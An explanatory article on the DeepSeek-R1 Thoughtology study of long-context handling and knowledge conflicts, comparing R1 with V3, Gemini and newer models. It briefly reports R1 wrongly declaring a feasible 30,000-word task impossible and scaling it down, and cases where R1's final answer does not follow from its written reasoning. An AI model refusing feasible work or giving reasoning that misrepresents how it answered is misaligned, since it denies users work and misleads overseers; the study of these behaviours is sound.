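# How DeepSeek-R1 handles long and conflicting context: the Thoughtology study by Sara Vera Marjanović and colleagues

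## The study, the model and two meanings of faithfulness

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Like other language models, it produces text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text so far. Before it answers, R1 writes out a long passage of working, which anyone can read. OpenAI's o1, released some months earlier, also worked this way, but OpenAI hid the working. Such models are called reasoning models, and the working is called a reasoning chain.

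Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, used this access to study R1 on tasks ranging from multiplication to moral dilemmas. Sections 5 and 6 cover a more ordinary situation, in which a user gives the model text to work from. The questions are whether R1 finds what is in the text, whether it follows the text even where it contradicts what R1 learned in training, and whether its written reasoning shows why it answered as it did.

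R1 is now an old model. The *'DeepSeek' directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists DeepSeek-V3.2 in 2025 and a preview of V4 in 2026. R1's scores come from one early reasoning model, and newer models may do much better or behave differently.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from a model it already had, DeepSeek-V3-Base. This base model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 37 billion are active at any one time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, which are often words or parts of words. DeepSeek also used the base model to make DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, which, unlike R1, answers without a separate reasoning chain.

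The reasoning came out of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce the kind of attempt that scored well. DeepSeek first applied this to the base model directly, and called the result R1-Zero. For each problem the model wrote a batch of attempts, and training favoured the ones that scored above the batch's average. Marjanović and colleagues write the score as a sum:

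R(y, x) = R_format(y, x) + R_correctness(y, x)

Here x is the problem and y is the model's response. The first term checks the response's layout, and the second checks its final answer. Under this scheme, R1-Zero's chains grew longer as training went on.

Training R1 itself took more steps. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on example chains, some of them from R1-Zero, and then ran reinforcement learning on problems that need a lot of reasoning. It then went back to the original base model and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 other examples. A last round of reinforcement learning used a wide mix of prompts and included safety training.

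Neither term in the formula rewards a model for following a document that contradicts its training or for accurately explaining how it reached its answer. If R1 does either, the behavior probably came from the fine-tuning examples or the last round of training, or arose as a by-product.

The fine-tuning also makes the tone of the chains hard to interpret. R1 writes "Hmm" and "Wait, let me make sure", as a person might when thinking aloud. But Marjanović and colleagues think DeepSeek probably filtered its training chains heavily, and corrected some afterwards, so that they showed certain patterns of reasoning. The human-sounding parts may come as much from that editing as from anything that developed in R1 without it.

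V3 is the closest comparison for R1 because the two share a base model. They also share some later training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statement that R1 reuses non-reasoning data from V3's fine-tuning. Shared training is therefore an obvious explanation for behavior the two models have in common. Differences between them probably come from R1's additional training, but the comparison can't show which step caused them.

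### Context, stored knowledge and conflict

A model's context is all the text available to it when it writes the next token, including the user's prompt, any documents, and its own reasoning so far. R1's reasoning chains often run to thousands of tokens, which take up room in the context alongside whatever the user supplied. Stored knowledge is what the model learned in training, which the study calls parametric knowledge because it is held in the model's parameters.

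Suppose a user pastes in a recipe that gives twenty minutes for a soft-boiled egg and asks how long to boil the egg. The recipe and the question are the context. The training data contained many recipes that give about six minutes, so that figure is part of the model's stored knowledge. Researchers call this mismatch between the context and the stored knowledge a knowledge conflict.

The right answer depends on the user. Someone who wants a soft egg needs the answer "six minutes", while someone proofreading a cookbook needs the printed figure, "twenty". Following the context is therefore different from being correct, and a model that sticks closely to a false passage will give false answers. The experiments in Section 6 are designed to create such conflicts, with false passages in one experiment and wrongly labelled examples in another.

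### Faithfulness to context and faithfulness of the chain

Researchers use "faithfulness" for two properties that are easy to confuse. An answer is faithful to its context if it follows the information in the prompt, while a reasoning chain is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

If R1 answers "twenty minutes" to the question about the egg, the answer is faithful to the context. Its chain might include a statement that six minutes would be normal, followed by the conclusion that the user wants an answer from the recipe. This chain is faithful only if that weighing led to the answer. R1 might instead have copied the number from the recipe and produced the weighing as plausible text, and a reader would see the same words either way.

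Section 6 measures only faithfulness to context. It scores how often R1's response contains the answer from the supplied passage, how often R1 declines to answer when the passage is irrelevant, and how often its labels match the original ones. The authors also measured the length of the reasoning chains and read some of them, and they found R1 pointing out a contradiction and then following the passage anyway. These results are good evidence of what R1 writes, but showing what causes its answers would require an intervention, such as changing the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

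Marjanović and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their discussion. They report some cases in which R1's final answer does not come from its reasoning chain, and they ask for deeper investigation before anyone makes stronger claims.

### The four stages of a chain, and rumination

After reading many of R1's reasoning chains, Marjanović and colleagues divided them into four stages. In the *problem definition*, R1 restates the task, usually ending with what it has to find. In the *bloom*, it breaks the problem into parts and reaches a first answer. Then come *reconstruction cycles*, which often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively" and re-examine something from the bloom. In the *final decision*, R1 states its confidence and gives its answer. In one example, a school problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 gets the correct total, three, in the bloom. It then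 re-examines the meaning of "half that much" several times and comes back to three each time. The authors call this rumination, after the way a cow chews its cud.

Besides rumination, some reconstruction cycles try a new approach and follow it through to an answer, and others start a new approach and drop it. To see how common each stage was, the authors had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label 400 chains according to their rules, and then inspected the labels themselves. They used 100 chains from each of four tasks, including the one on faithfulness to context. R1's problem definitions were about the same length in every task, and most of the variation in chain length came from the reconstruction cycles. The bloom is usually the longest cycle, but the context task was an exception, and its chains were relatively short.

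They measured rumination in two ways. One is the share of five-word sequences in a chain that are repeats. The other is the variety of its vocabulary:

H_norm = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

N is the number of words in the chain, and p(w) is the fraction of them that are the word w. A chain in which no word appeared twice would score 1, and heavy repetition lowers the score. On harder mathematics problems, R1's chains had more repeated sequences and a less varied vocabulary. Both measures depend only on wording, so a chain that keeps quoting a source document will look repetitive even if each quotation serves a new purpose.

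### Authors, versions and setup

The study has 17 authors, most of them at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and at McGill University. Siva Reddy started the project. Sara Vera Marjanović and Arkil Patel are joint first authors. Marjanović helped design and implement all the experiments, did the work on the four stages, and co-led the writing. Patel wrote the first version of the code and worked on both sections about context. Parishad BehnamGhader worked on Section 6.

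Marjanović, who is affiliated with the University of Copenhagen and Mila, works on explainability, the study of why a model produces the output it does. She has long been interested in knowledge conflicts, and the earlier paper *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also studied them.

The authors posted the study on 2 April 2025 and revised it on 12 May 2025 and 15 January 2026. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2026) published the work in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The 2026 version added tests of two newer reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, but only on mathematics. R1 was the only reasoning model tested in the experiments on context.

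The 2026 version also changed some important numbers in Section 5. Two of the tests in that section, CHASE-QA and CHASE-Code, come from a set called CHASE. In CHASE-QA a model answers questions from several long documents, and in CHASE-Code it adds to a large body of existing code. The May 2025 version used random samples from these tests, while the 2026 version used them in full. The outside comparison was Gemini-1.5-Pro, a Google model without R1's kind of reasoning training.

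| Test | Version | Examples | Gemini-1.5-Pro | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE-QA | May 2025 | 200 | 58 | 36 | 15 |
| CHASE-QA | January 2026 | 671 | 63.2 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| CHASE-Code | May 2025 | 100 | 42 | 38 | 22 |
| CHASE-Code | January 2026 | 500 | 38.2 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

R1's lead over V3 shrank from 21 points to about 11 on documents and from 16 points to zero on code. Sample size may not fully explain the code result, because the 100 examples in the earlier version all came from the algorithms part of the test. Still, the fuller test found no gap on code, so the 2025 figures do not prove that reasoning training helps with large bodies of code.

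The authors used the full 671-billion-parameter R1 for all their experiments, through Together, a company that runs open models for paying users. Unless they state otherwise, they set the temperature to 0.6 and did not limit the length of R1's output. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0.6 the same question can get different answers on different runs. The authors allowed for this on one set of competition mathematics problems by sampling 50 chains per problem. The tables for the context experiments give a single figure for each condition, without a margin of error.

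Those margins are wide because several of the context experiments used 100 examples, and one used 50. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, the 95% margin is about nine points in either direction, just from chance in which questions were sampled.

Marjanović and colleagues describe all of this work as "initial investigations". They acknowledge that some of their analyses rest on reading a small number of chains and that they used few datasets for each question, partly because of the cost of running R1. They wrote in 2025 that they would not expect major qualitative differences from repeating the experiments at scale, which looks too optimistic, at least for CHASE-Code.

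They also compared R1 with few other models. OpenAI keeps o1's reasoning chains secret, which ruled out the most natural comparison, so they could not tell which of R1's behaviors are common to reasoning models in general. They also could not trace those behaviors to their source, because DeepSeek has not released R1's training data.

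## Does reasoning help R1 with long inputs?

R1 has to handle long context even when the user's prompt is short, because its own reasoning chain also takes up context. Marjanović and colleagues therefore tested whether R1 could find a fact in a very long text, work out answers from long documents and code, and recall something it had written near the start of its own chain.

### Finding one fact in 120,000 tokens

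In a needle test, the researcher hides one out-of-place sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. The model only has to find the sentence, so the test needs almost no reasoning. Marjanović and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 facts about an imaginary user, for example that the user sees the snooze button as a test of human willpower. R1 could not have learned these in training. For each fact, they assembled a 120,000-token text from random CHASE-QA documents and inserted the fact at a random point between 10% and 50% of the way in.

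R1 found 95 of the 100 facts, while Gemini-1.5-Pro had a perfect score. When asked about the snooze button, R1 found the sentence in the eighth document, wrote in its reasoning chain that it was out of place among material about medication, and answered correctly.

At least one of R1's failures went beyond missing the hidden fact, which in this case was that WiFi strength determines the user's mood. R1 began to restate the question, broke off mid-sentence, and started a tutorial in Chinese on the singleton pattern, a way of programming that allows only one object of a certain kind to exist. It then stopped without finishing its reasoning or giving an answer.

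R1 failed five needle tests and Gemini failed none, which is weak evidence that Gemini is better at the task. Thoughtology doesn't give the number of items behind Gemini's score. If Gemini answered the same 100 items as R1, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06, so two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time. Thoughtology reports no needle score for V3, so the test can't show whether R1's reasoning training helped or hurt.

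### Working from documents and code

CHASE-QA and CHASE-Code require more than retrieval, and V3 was tested on both. The documents for each CHASE-QA question total about 6,000 tokens. R1 scored 45.2% on the full test, with about 76 more correct answers than V3 and about 121 fewer than Gemini. The 95% margin of error on the difference between R1 and V3 is about five percentage points either way, so either gap is very unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be chosen.

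Marjanović and colleagues found that many of R1's wrong answers were incomplete. One question was about what a company's board must do before the company first sells shares to the public. R1 found the board vote in one document, the shareholder vote in another and the financial audit in a third. But it left out the prospectus for investors, so GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the whole answer wrong. R1's score of 45.2% therefore doesn't mean that it misread the documents more than half the time. Partial credit would have raised its score, though it might have raised Gemini's too.

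The inputs in CHASE-Code are longer, averaging about 17,000 tokens. R1 and V3 solved the same number of the 500 tasks, and Gemini solved 8 more, a difference well within chance. With 500 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between R1 and V3 is about six percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a modest benefit or harm from reasoning training.

In one of its failures on code, R1 went into a loop. The task was to get the error at each round of a calculation using functions already in the codebase, but the relevant function returned only the final results. R1 pointed this out in its reasoning chain and suggested computing the error once at the end. It then objected that the task required the error at every round, and repeated its suggestion in the same words. The authors saw the same rumination in mathematics problems, but here R1 seemed unable to get out of it.

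Marjanović and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't seem to help a model much with large bodies of code. They note that DeepSeek found something similar on SWE-Bench, which also uses whole code repositories. R1 performed about as well there as the best non-reasoning models of the time. This makes the conclusion more plausible for R1, but is too little evidence to extend it to reasoning models in general.

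### Recalling its own reasoning

To test R1's recall of its own output, Marjanović and colleagues first asked it to state a historical fact, write at least 30,000 words about the nineteenth century, and then repeat the fact. They also told it that its context length was 128,000 tokens and that the request was feasible. R1 still wrote in its reasoning chain that 30,000 words was impossible, and settled on short descriptions of 20 events.

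To make R1 write at length, the researchers asked it to state a historical fact, solve ten problems from the AIME (a difficult American school mathematics competition), and then restate the fact. In one successful run, R1 chose a fact about the Battle of the Alamo and repeated it correctly after a reasoning chain of nearly 30,000 tokens.

The authors ran this 50 times. In 30% of the runs R1 never stated a fact at the start, so there was nothing to recall. In the remaining 35 it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time. Multiplying the two gives the rate at which R1 did the whole task:

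0.70 × 0.85 ≈ 0.60

R1 therefore completed both steps in about 30 of the 50 runs. But skipping the opening fact is a failure to follow instructions, so only the 85% measures recall. That figure comes from 35 runs, and its margin of error, roughly 12 points either way, is too wide to show that R1 recalls its own chain less well than it retrieves facts from a prompt. Thoughtology reports no other model's results on this task, so its results don't show whether reasoning training affects recall or whether any model would do the same after writing that much.

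Some of the recall failures were breakdowns like the one in the needle test. In one run, R1 chose the Louisiana Purchase and solved the first problem, but on the second it began producing what looks like text from a homework-help website, with usernames, dates and an unrelated equation to solve.

### How often R1 breaks down

The authors call R1 "overwhelmed" in these episodes but are inconsistent about how frequent the episodes are, writing "often" in the introduction's list of main findings, "occasionally" later in the introduction, and "sometimes" in Section 5. They call the observation anecdotal and give no count.

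The study's other results put a rough upper limit on how often R1 breaks down. R1 failed on only five needle items, so if every breakdown made it fail the item, as in the WiFi example, there were at most five breakdowns in 100 items. In the recall experiment, R1 stated a fact and then failed to repeat it in only five or six runs. "Sometimes" fits these results much better than "often". Still, even a failure rate of a few percent could matter a great deal to someone running R1 on thousands of documents.

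Marjanović and colleagues suggest that R1 may be reproducing text from its training data or showing language drift, in which a model's output gradually moves away from normal language during further training. The programming tutorial and the homework site both look like ordinary web pages, which fits the first explanation a little better, but the authors don't report looking for the originals.

The setup may also have contributed, though this is conjecture. If R1's limit was 128,000 tokens, a 120,000-token text left only about 8,000 for the question, the reasoning chain and the answer, and R1 may perform badly near its limit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Louisiana Purchase run went wrong on the second of ten problems, probably far short of the limit. The software of Together, the hosting company, could also have introduced errors. Running the same prompts on another host,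 and with shorter texts, would help test these explanations.

### Did the reasoning training help?

The evidence that reasoning helped R1 with long inputs comes from CHASE-QA, where R1 scored 11.4 points higher than V3, which shares its base model. R1 didn't score below V3 on either of the tests that both models took. This is easy to miss because the authors emphasise that Gemini, a non-reasoning model, beat R1. Nothing in these experiments suggests that reasoning training made R1 worse at handling long inputs.

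Marjanović and colleagues accept that reasoning training helped R1, but they emphasise its limits more. In their view, learning to reason doesn't replace learning to use a long context. Gemini beat R1 on all three tests that compared them, and R1 only tied with V3 on code. They note that Google had optimised Gemini specifically for long contexts, and they consider their results consistent with three parallel studies from 2025, by Gao et al., Kim et al. and Maekawa et al.

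The comparison with Gemini is poor evidence for that explanation, though it may well be true. Gemini is a different model from another company, so its lead could have many causes. The sizes of the gaps don't fit the explanation well either. R1 trailed Gemini by 18 points on CHASE-QA, where the inputs average 6,000 tokens, and by 5 points on the needle test, where they are 20 times as long. The tasks are too different for a clean comparison, but if length were R1's main problem, its worst result would probably not be on the shortest inputs. A tendency to leave out required points would explain the CHASE-QA result at least as well.

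A better test would compare models with and without R1-style reasoning as the input grows. Wang, Li and Zeng (2025) came close to this in *Beyond Isolated Capabilities* with distilled models, smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output. They gave each model a factual question and 10 to 80 documents, only one of which was known to contain the answer, and placed that document in ten different positions.

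All four distilled models beat their originals, by 2.8 to 7.6 points on average. Without documents, three of the four did worse than their originals, so the gains probably came from using the text better rather than from extra knowledge. Asking the originals to reason step by step helped one and made the other three worse. The distilled models were also better at finding answers in the middle of the input, where language models often miss them.

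The gain didn't always grow as inputs got longer. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model it rose from 2.4 points with 10 documents to 13.3 with 80, but for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it fell from 8.0 to 2.2. Wang and colleagues list three of the originals as plain base models, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer questions properly rather than from reasoning. The fourth, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, is the most informative case because it already had instruction training. Its average gain was the smallest, but it rose from zero with 10 documents to 4.8 points with 80.

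### Newer models

DeepSeek's later models allow a closer comparison because users can turn reasoning on or off in the same model. The research firm SemiAnalysis dates the preview release of DeepSeek-V4 to 24 April 2026. V4 comes in two sizes, Pro and the smaller Flash, and accepts up to a million tokens. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives scores at that length on MRCR, a retrieval test, and on CorpusQA, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use. "High" and "Max" are levels of reasoning effort.

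| Test at one million tokens | Model | Reasoning off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | V4-Flash | 37.5 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| MRCR | V4-Pro | 44.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| CorpusQA | V4-Flash | 15.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| CorpusQA | V4-Pro | 35.6 | 56.5 | 62.0 |

Reasoning made a very large difference, and most of the gain came at the lower of the two effort levels. DeepSeek had also redesigned V4 for long inputs, so good long-context design and reasoning seem to complement each other here. However, DeepSeek trained V4 to work in several modes, and a model trained only to answer directly might do better than V4 does with reasoning off.

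At maximum effort, V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 76.3 on MRCR and 53.8 on CorpusQA, but trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 92.9 and 71.7. V4's retrieval held steady up to 128,000 tokens, the longest input R1 can take, and declined beyond that.

DeepSeek's September 2026 report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, provides less evidence on this question. Before any reasoning training, the V4.1-Flash base model scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash saves computation by attending to only selected parts of a long context, and DeepSeek warns that the model may select the wrong parts in cases the company hasn't tested.

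A long input can also change how a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five newer reasoning models hard mathematics and science problems, with and without a long passage of Shakespeare before each problem. All five wrote shorter reasoning chains after the Shakespeare on both sets of problems, and accuracy fell in nine of the ten comparisons. The worst case was gpt-oss-120b on the science questions, where the chains shrank by about two thirds and accuracy dropped from 78.3% to 57.6%. On the same questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's chains shrank by about 15% and its accuracy did not fall.

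Most of the lost text was the model checking its answer. In Qwen3-32B, the part of the chain before the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, and the part after it by 36%. To test whether the irrelevant text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues deleted the last 64 tokens of almost finished chains and had the model rewrite them. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. Since the chain up to that point was identical, the added text must have made the model more likely to stop.

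This might help explain R1's incomplete answers on CHASE-QA, since a model that stops checking early is more likely to miss a required point. But Rodionov and colleagues didn't test R1, and their Shakespeare text was unrelated to the problems, whereas the CHASE-QA documents contain the answers. R1's chains grew longer when Marjanović and colleagues gave it irrelevant passages in a different experiment. Comparing R1's chains on the same CHASE-QA questions, with and without the surplus documents, would show whether the extra length made R1 stop checking early.

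## Does R1 follow the text it is given or its stored knowledge?

Marjanović and colleagues tested whether R1 follows the information it is given when that information is wrong, first with false passages and then with wrongly labelled examples.

### True, false and irrelevant passages

The first experiment used 100 questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of questions people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote two more passages for each question. One resembled the original but supported a false answer, and the other stayed on the topic but left out the answer. For example, the true passage gives Saltfjellet, a mountain range in the north, as the answer to the question of where you cross the Arctic Circle in Norway. The false passage gives Oslo, and the third describes fjords, Vikings and the Northern Lights.

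For the true and false passages, Marjanović and colleagues measured recall, the share of responses that contain the reference answer. The reference answer for a false passage is the false one, so high recall there means the model usually repeated the error. For the irrelevant passages, they counted how often the model declined to answer.

| Passage | What the authors counted | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
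| True | Response contains the true answer | 69% | 70% |
| False | Response contains the false answer | 78% | 78% |
| Irrelevant | Model says "I don't know" or similar | 93% | 94% |

R1 answered "Oslo" when given the false passage about Norway, although its reasoning chain mentions Saltfjellet. It also answered that veins carry blood away from the heart when given a passage that swapped the roles of veins and arteries. In an exception to its usual refusals, R1 read the irrelevant passage about Norway and answered "Saltfjellet" from stored knowledge.

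### Film reviews with reversed labels

The second experiment used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. For each of 100 test sentences, the prompt contained a new sample of 32 labelled examples, 16 for each label, followed by the test sentence. It contained no instructions, so R1 had to infer the task from the examples. Marjanović and colleagues reversed some of the example labels and scored R1's answers against the true labels.

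| Example labels reversed | Answers matching the true label | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 25% | 94% | 6% |
| 50% | 74% | 26% |
| 75% | 30% | 70% |
| 100% | 6% | 94% |

When all the examples had the wrong label, up to 94% of R1's answers followed them. This is an upper limit because it counts every answer that missed the true label, and R1 may occasionally have given neither of the two labels.

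The even split is more revealing. Half the examples pointed one way and half the other, so a model relying on them alone would have scored about 50%. R1 scored 74%, which means that stored knowledge mostly won. As a rough model, suppose that R1 answered a share *s* of the items from stored knowledge, always correctly, and guessed the rest:

s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.74, so s ≈ 0.48

Under this model, stored knowledge determined about half the answers and the other half were random guesses. R1 also followed the wrong labels only when they were a clear majority. Linear interpolation between the scores at 50% and 75% reversed labels puts the crossover at about 64%, or 20 of the 32 examples.

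To follow the reversed labels, R1 only had to set aside their usual meaning. It still used its knowledge of film reviews, since it had to recognise that a review was scathing to label it "Positive" so consistently. The prompt did not specify that the labels described sentiment, so it was sensible to infer that they were reversed. This conflict is milder than one in which a passage places the Arctic Circle at Oslo.

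DeepSeek advises against putting examples in R1's prompts because this "few-shot prompting" "consistently degrades its performance" (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). This effect can't explain the fall to 6%, because a model that was merely confused by examples would drift towards 50%. The advice also doesn't hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.77% without examples to 91.29% with 30.

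### The case that R1 puts context first

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that R1 strongly tends to follow what the user provides, even when that contradicts its stored knowledge. The two experiments support each other because R1 went along with wrong information in both, though the tasks were very different. In the examples about Norway and veins, R1's reasoning chain contains the right answer, so its wrong answers weren't due to a lack of knowledge.

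This is also how many developers want a model to behave. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and passes the results to a model, which answers from them. The documents may be private or newer than the model's training data. A model that relied on its stored knowledge instead would give last year's prices even when the documents included this year's price list. Filling gaps from memory would also make its answers harder to trace to a source, so R1's refusals are an advantage.

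Thoughtology gives one example of the benefit of following the supplied text. When Marjanović and colleagues asked R1 who the president of the United States was without supplying a passage, it replied that the 2024 election had not yet happened. When they asked about 2025 and supplied a passage on the election result, it answered "Trump". They did not test updated facts systematically.

### What the prompts asked for

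A simpler explanation also fits the passage results: R1 followed its instructions. The prompt read "Please answer the following question given the following passages", and a person given that instruction on a reading test would also write "Oslo". For refusals, the appendix gives a separate prompt with an instruction to respond "I don't know" if the answer was not in the passages and could not be inferred from them. The 94% therefore mostly measures whether R1 followed that instruction. Without it, R1 might have answered many of those questions from stored knowledge.

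DeepSeek's training makes this explanation plausible. In the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, R1-Zero, which had only the first kind of reinforcement learning, scored 46.6% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and the finished R1 scored 83.3%.

Prompt wording can have a very large effect on whether a model follows a false text. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods of changing how language models use context on 11 models without R1-style reasoning. One test set, CounterFact, consists of short false statements, such as a wrong birthplace for Barack Obama. Better prompts alone brought the models close to perfect agreement with these statements. Better prompts helped much less on more realistic material, so wording is probably not the only factor in whether a model follows the text.

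In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) came closer to separating the two explanations by holding the facts constant and changing the task. They first established what each model believed, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with those beliefs. Told to answer only from stored knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its beliefs, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. So a plausible false passage can sway a model even when it is told to ignore the passage. Stored knowledge can also interfere when a model is told to use only the passage. On that task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its beliefs.

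The study did not test R1 on the same 100 false passages with different instructions, such as "use the passage and anything else you know". If R1 still answered "Oslo", the study's interpretation would be much stronger.

The scoring may also make R1 appear, in the first table, to follow false passages more readily than true ones. The study's prompt to GPT-4o-mini limited false answers to one word, and recall depends on matching a string. "Oslo" is easy to match, whereas a response can express a longer true answer correctly in different words and get no credit. A short word can also appear by accident. If the reference answer for the false passage on veins was "away", a response explaining that *arteries* carry blood away from the heart would count as following the passage. With 100 questions per condition, the eight-point gap could also be due to chance.

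Thoughtology also reports no scores for R1 answering the 100 questions without a passage. Where R1 didn't know the true answer, the false passage contradicted nothing, and following it was the only sensible response. The 78% therefore mixes, in unknown proportions, real knowledge conflicts with questions on which R1 had no stored answer.

### Which facts and which passages

Some facts may be easier to override than others. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared static facts with facts that change over time and disputed facts. They expected a model's training data to contain conflicting versions of the changing and disputed facts, and found that these were harder to override with context. This is a problem for retrieval, because changing facts most need updating.

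Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated the experiments and got the same pattern. Llama 2 Chat changed its answer to match the passage for 73% of static facts, 58% of changing facts and 51% of disputed ones. But an earlier benchmark, MULAN, found that changing facts were easier to update. It used prompts that began "Imagine that…" followed by the altered fact, and counted how often the answer changed. DYNAMICQA's main score instead measures how far a natural passage shifts the probabilities of the model's answers.

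To find the source of the disagreement, Dey and colleagues applied each study's method to the other's data. MULAN's finding still held, but DYNAMICQA's results were mixed, with changing facts harder to update in three of four models. DYNAMICQA's labels may be part of the problem. It used Wikipedia edit counts to identify changing facts, and 1,369 of its 2,495 "temporal" facts had a count of two, one more than the static facts. Some concerned things that don't change, such as who directed a film. Model size also mattered, since MULAN's pattern appeared only in the middle of three sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

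It is therefore unclear whether changing facts are harder to override. Both studies found large differences between kinds of fact, but neither tested R1. Marjanović and colleagues did not report R1's results by kind of fact, so the 78% could combine very different rates.

The style of a passage also affects whether a model follows it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two well-known results that seem to contradict each other. In a 2021 study, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when researchers swapped a name in an existing passage. In a 2024 study, models followed 96% of fluent passages written to support a false answer. The 2026 paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The false passages given to R1 were also fluent. The one about veins, for example, changed the details about muscle and valves to fit the error. One would therefore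 expect R1 to follow such passages at a high rate.

Marjanović had earlier helped show that artificial passages can mislead researchers. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRUID, a dataset built from 1,329 claims on fact-checking sites and evidence retrieved from the web, and compared it with two synthetic datasets using Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. The paper's score measures how far a piece of evidence moves a model's verdict in the right direction, as a share of the largest possible move. For instance, if evidence for a claim raises the probability of "True" from 0.6 to 0.8, that is half of the possible increase, so that part of the score is 0.5.

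Evidence supporting a claim moved the models more in the synthetic datasets than in DRUID. Synthetic evidence against a claim often pushed models away from the evidence, which real evidence rarely did. The false passages given to R1 resemble the supporting kind, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each one to support a particular answer, so the 78% is probably too high for real documents. But this extrapolates from two small models on a different task. A firmer conclusion is that R1's experiment left out the ambiguous evidence common in real searches, since about half of what the search returned took no clear position or was insufficient to judge the claim.

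### R1 against V3 on other tests

R1 and V3 scored within a point of each other in all three passage conditions, so there is no sign that reasoning training changed the outcome. But a test with 100 questions could easily miss a difference of five points. Thoughtology also did not test V3 on the reversed labels.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) does find differences. It is mainly about a new training method but includes R1 and V3 as comparisons. The first four tests below score whether a model gives the answer that the context supports. In the last three, a checking model compares each response with its source, and a single unsupported statement makes the whole response fail.

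| Test | Task | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | Questions on true passages | 76.5 | 80.7 |
| ConFiQA | The same kind of questions on false passages | 58.6 | 74.3 |
| Counterfactual NaturalQuestions | Questions on altered passages | 67.3 | 70.2 |
| FaithEval | Multiple choice with false evidence | 51.0 | 60.1 |
| XSum | Summarising news | 82.8 | 80.3 |
| WikiLarge | Simplifying text | 85.6 | 83.0 |
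| CLAPNQ | Long answers from a source | 71.0 | 73.5 |

R1 followed false passages more often than V3 in all three tests that used them. The first two rows are the most useful because ConFiQA is the false counterpart of FiQA. V3 scored 17.9 points lower with false passages than with true ones, while R1 scored only 6.4 points lower. If R1 were only better at reading, it would have gained about equally on both tests, so it seems more likely than V3 to accept a false passage.

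Reasoning may be part of the cause, since Sun and colleagues found that asking models for a rationale made them rely more on context. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without reasoning, and in the same 2025 tests, reasoning raised its score by 11.4 points on FaithEval but by only 2.7 on ConFiQA and 2.0 on the altered NaturalQuestions. R1's lead on ConFiQA is much larger than 2.7 points, so it probably comes partly from the rest of DeepSeek's training.

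There is less evidence that R1 strays from its source more than V3 does. R1 added unsupported material slightly more often than V3 in summaries and simplifications and less often in long answers, with each gap around 2.5 points.

R1 does worse when it has no source to work from. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), R1 made more false or unsupported claims than V3 on all six tests of long factual answers, while giving less detail. These tests measure the accuracy of stored knowledge, so a model can do badly on them and still stick closely to a document it is given.

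### Newer models and the needs of the user

Newer reasoning models also adopt false information from documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6-27B. Unlike the R1 study, it used only questions that the models reliably answered correctly without a document, so every false document contradicted their stored knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, the models together chose the document's false answer more than half the time, except on FaithEval, where the false claims are easier to spot. GPT and Claude kept their stored answer most often. The models pointed out the conflict in only about a third of their answers, and those answers were much more likely to be correct.

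As with the egg recipe, whether a model should follow a false passage depends on what the user needs. An editor checking a guidebook for errors needs the answer the book gives, "Oslo", while a driver planning a trip from it needs the correct one, "Saltfjellet". Following a false passage is riskier when the user passes the answer on. If a nurse asks for a patient leaflet based on a faulty document, patients may act on the error without seeing the source.

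Luo and colleagues tested requests like this, in which the user doesn't realise the document is wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and was the most likely to correct the error when it complied.
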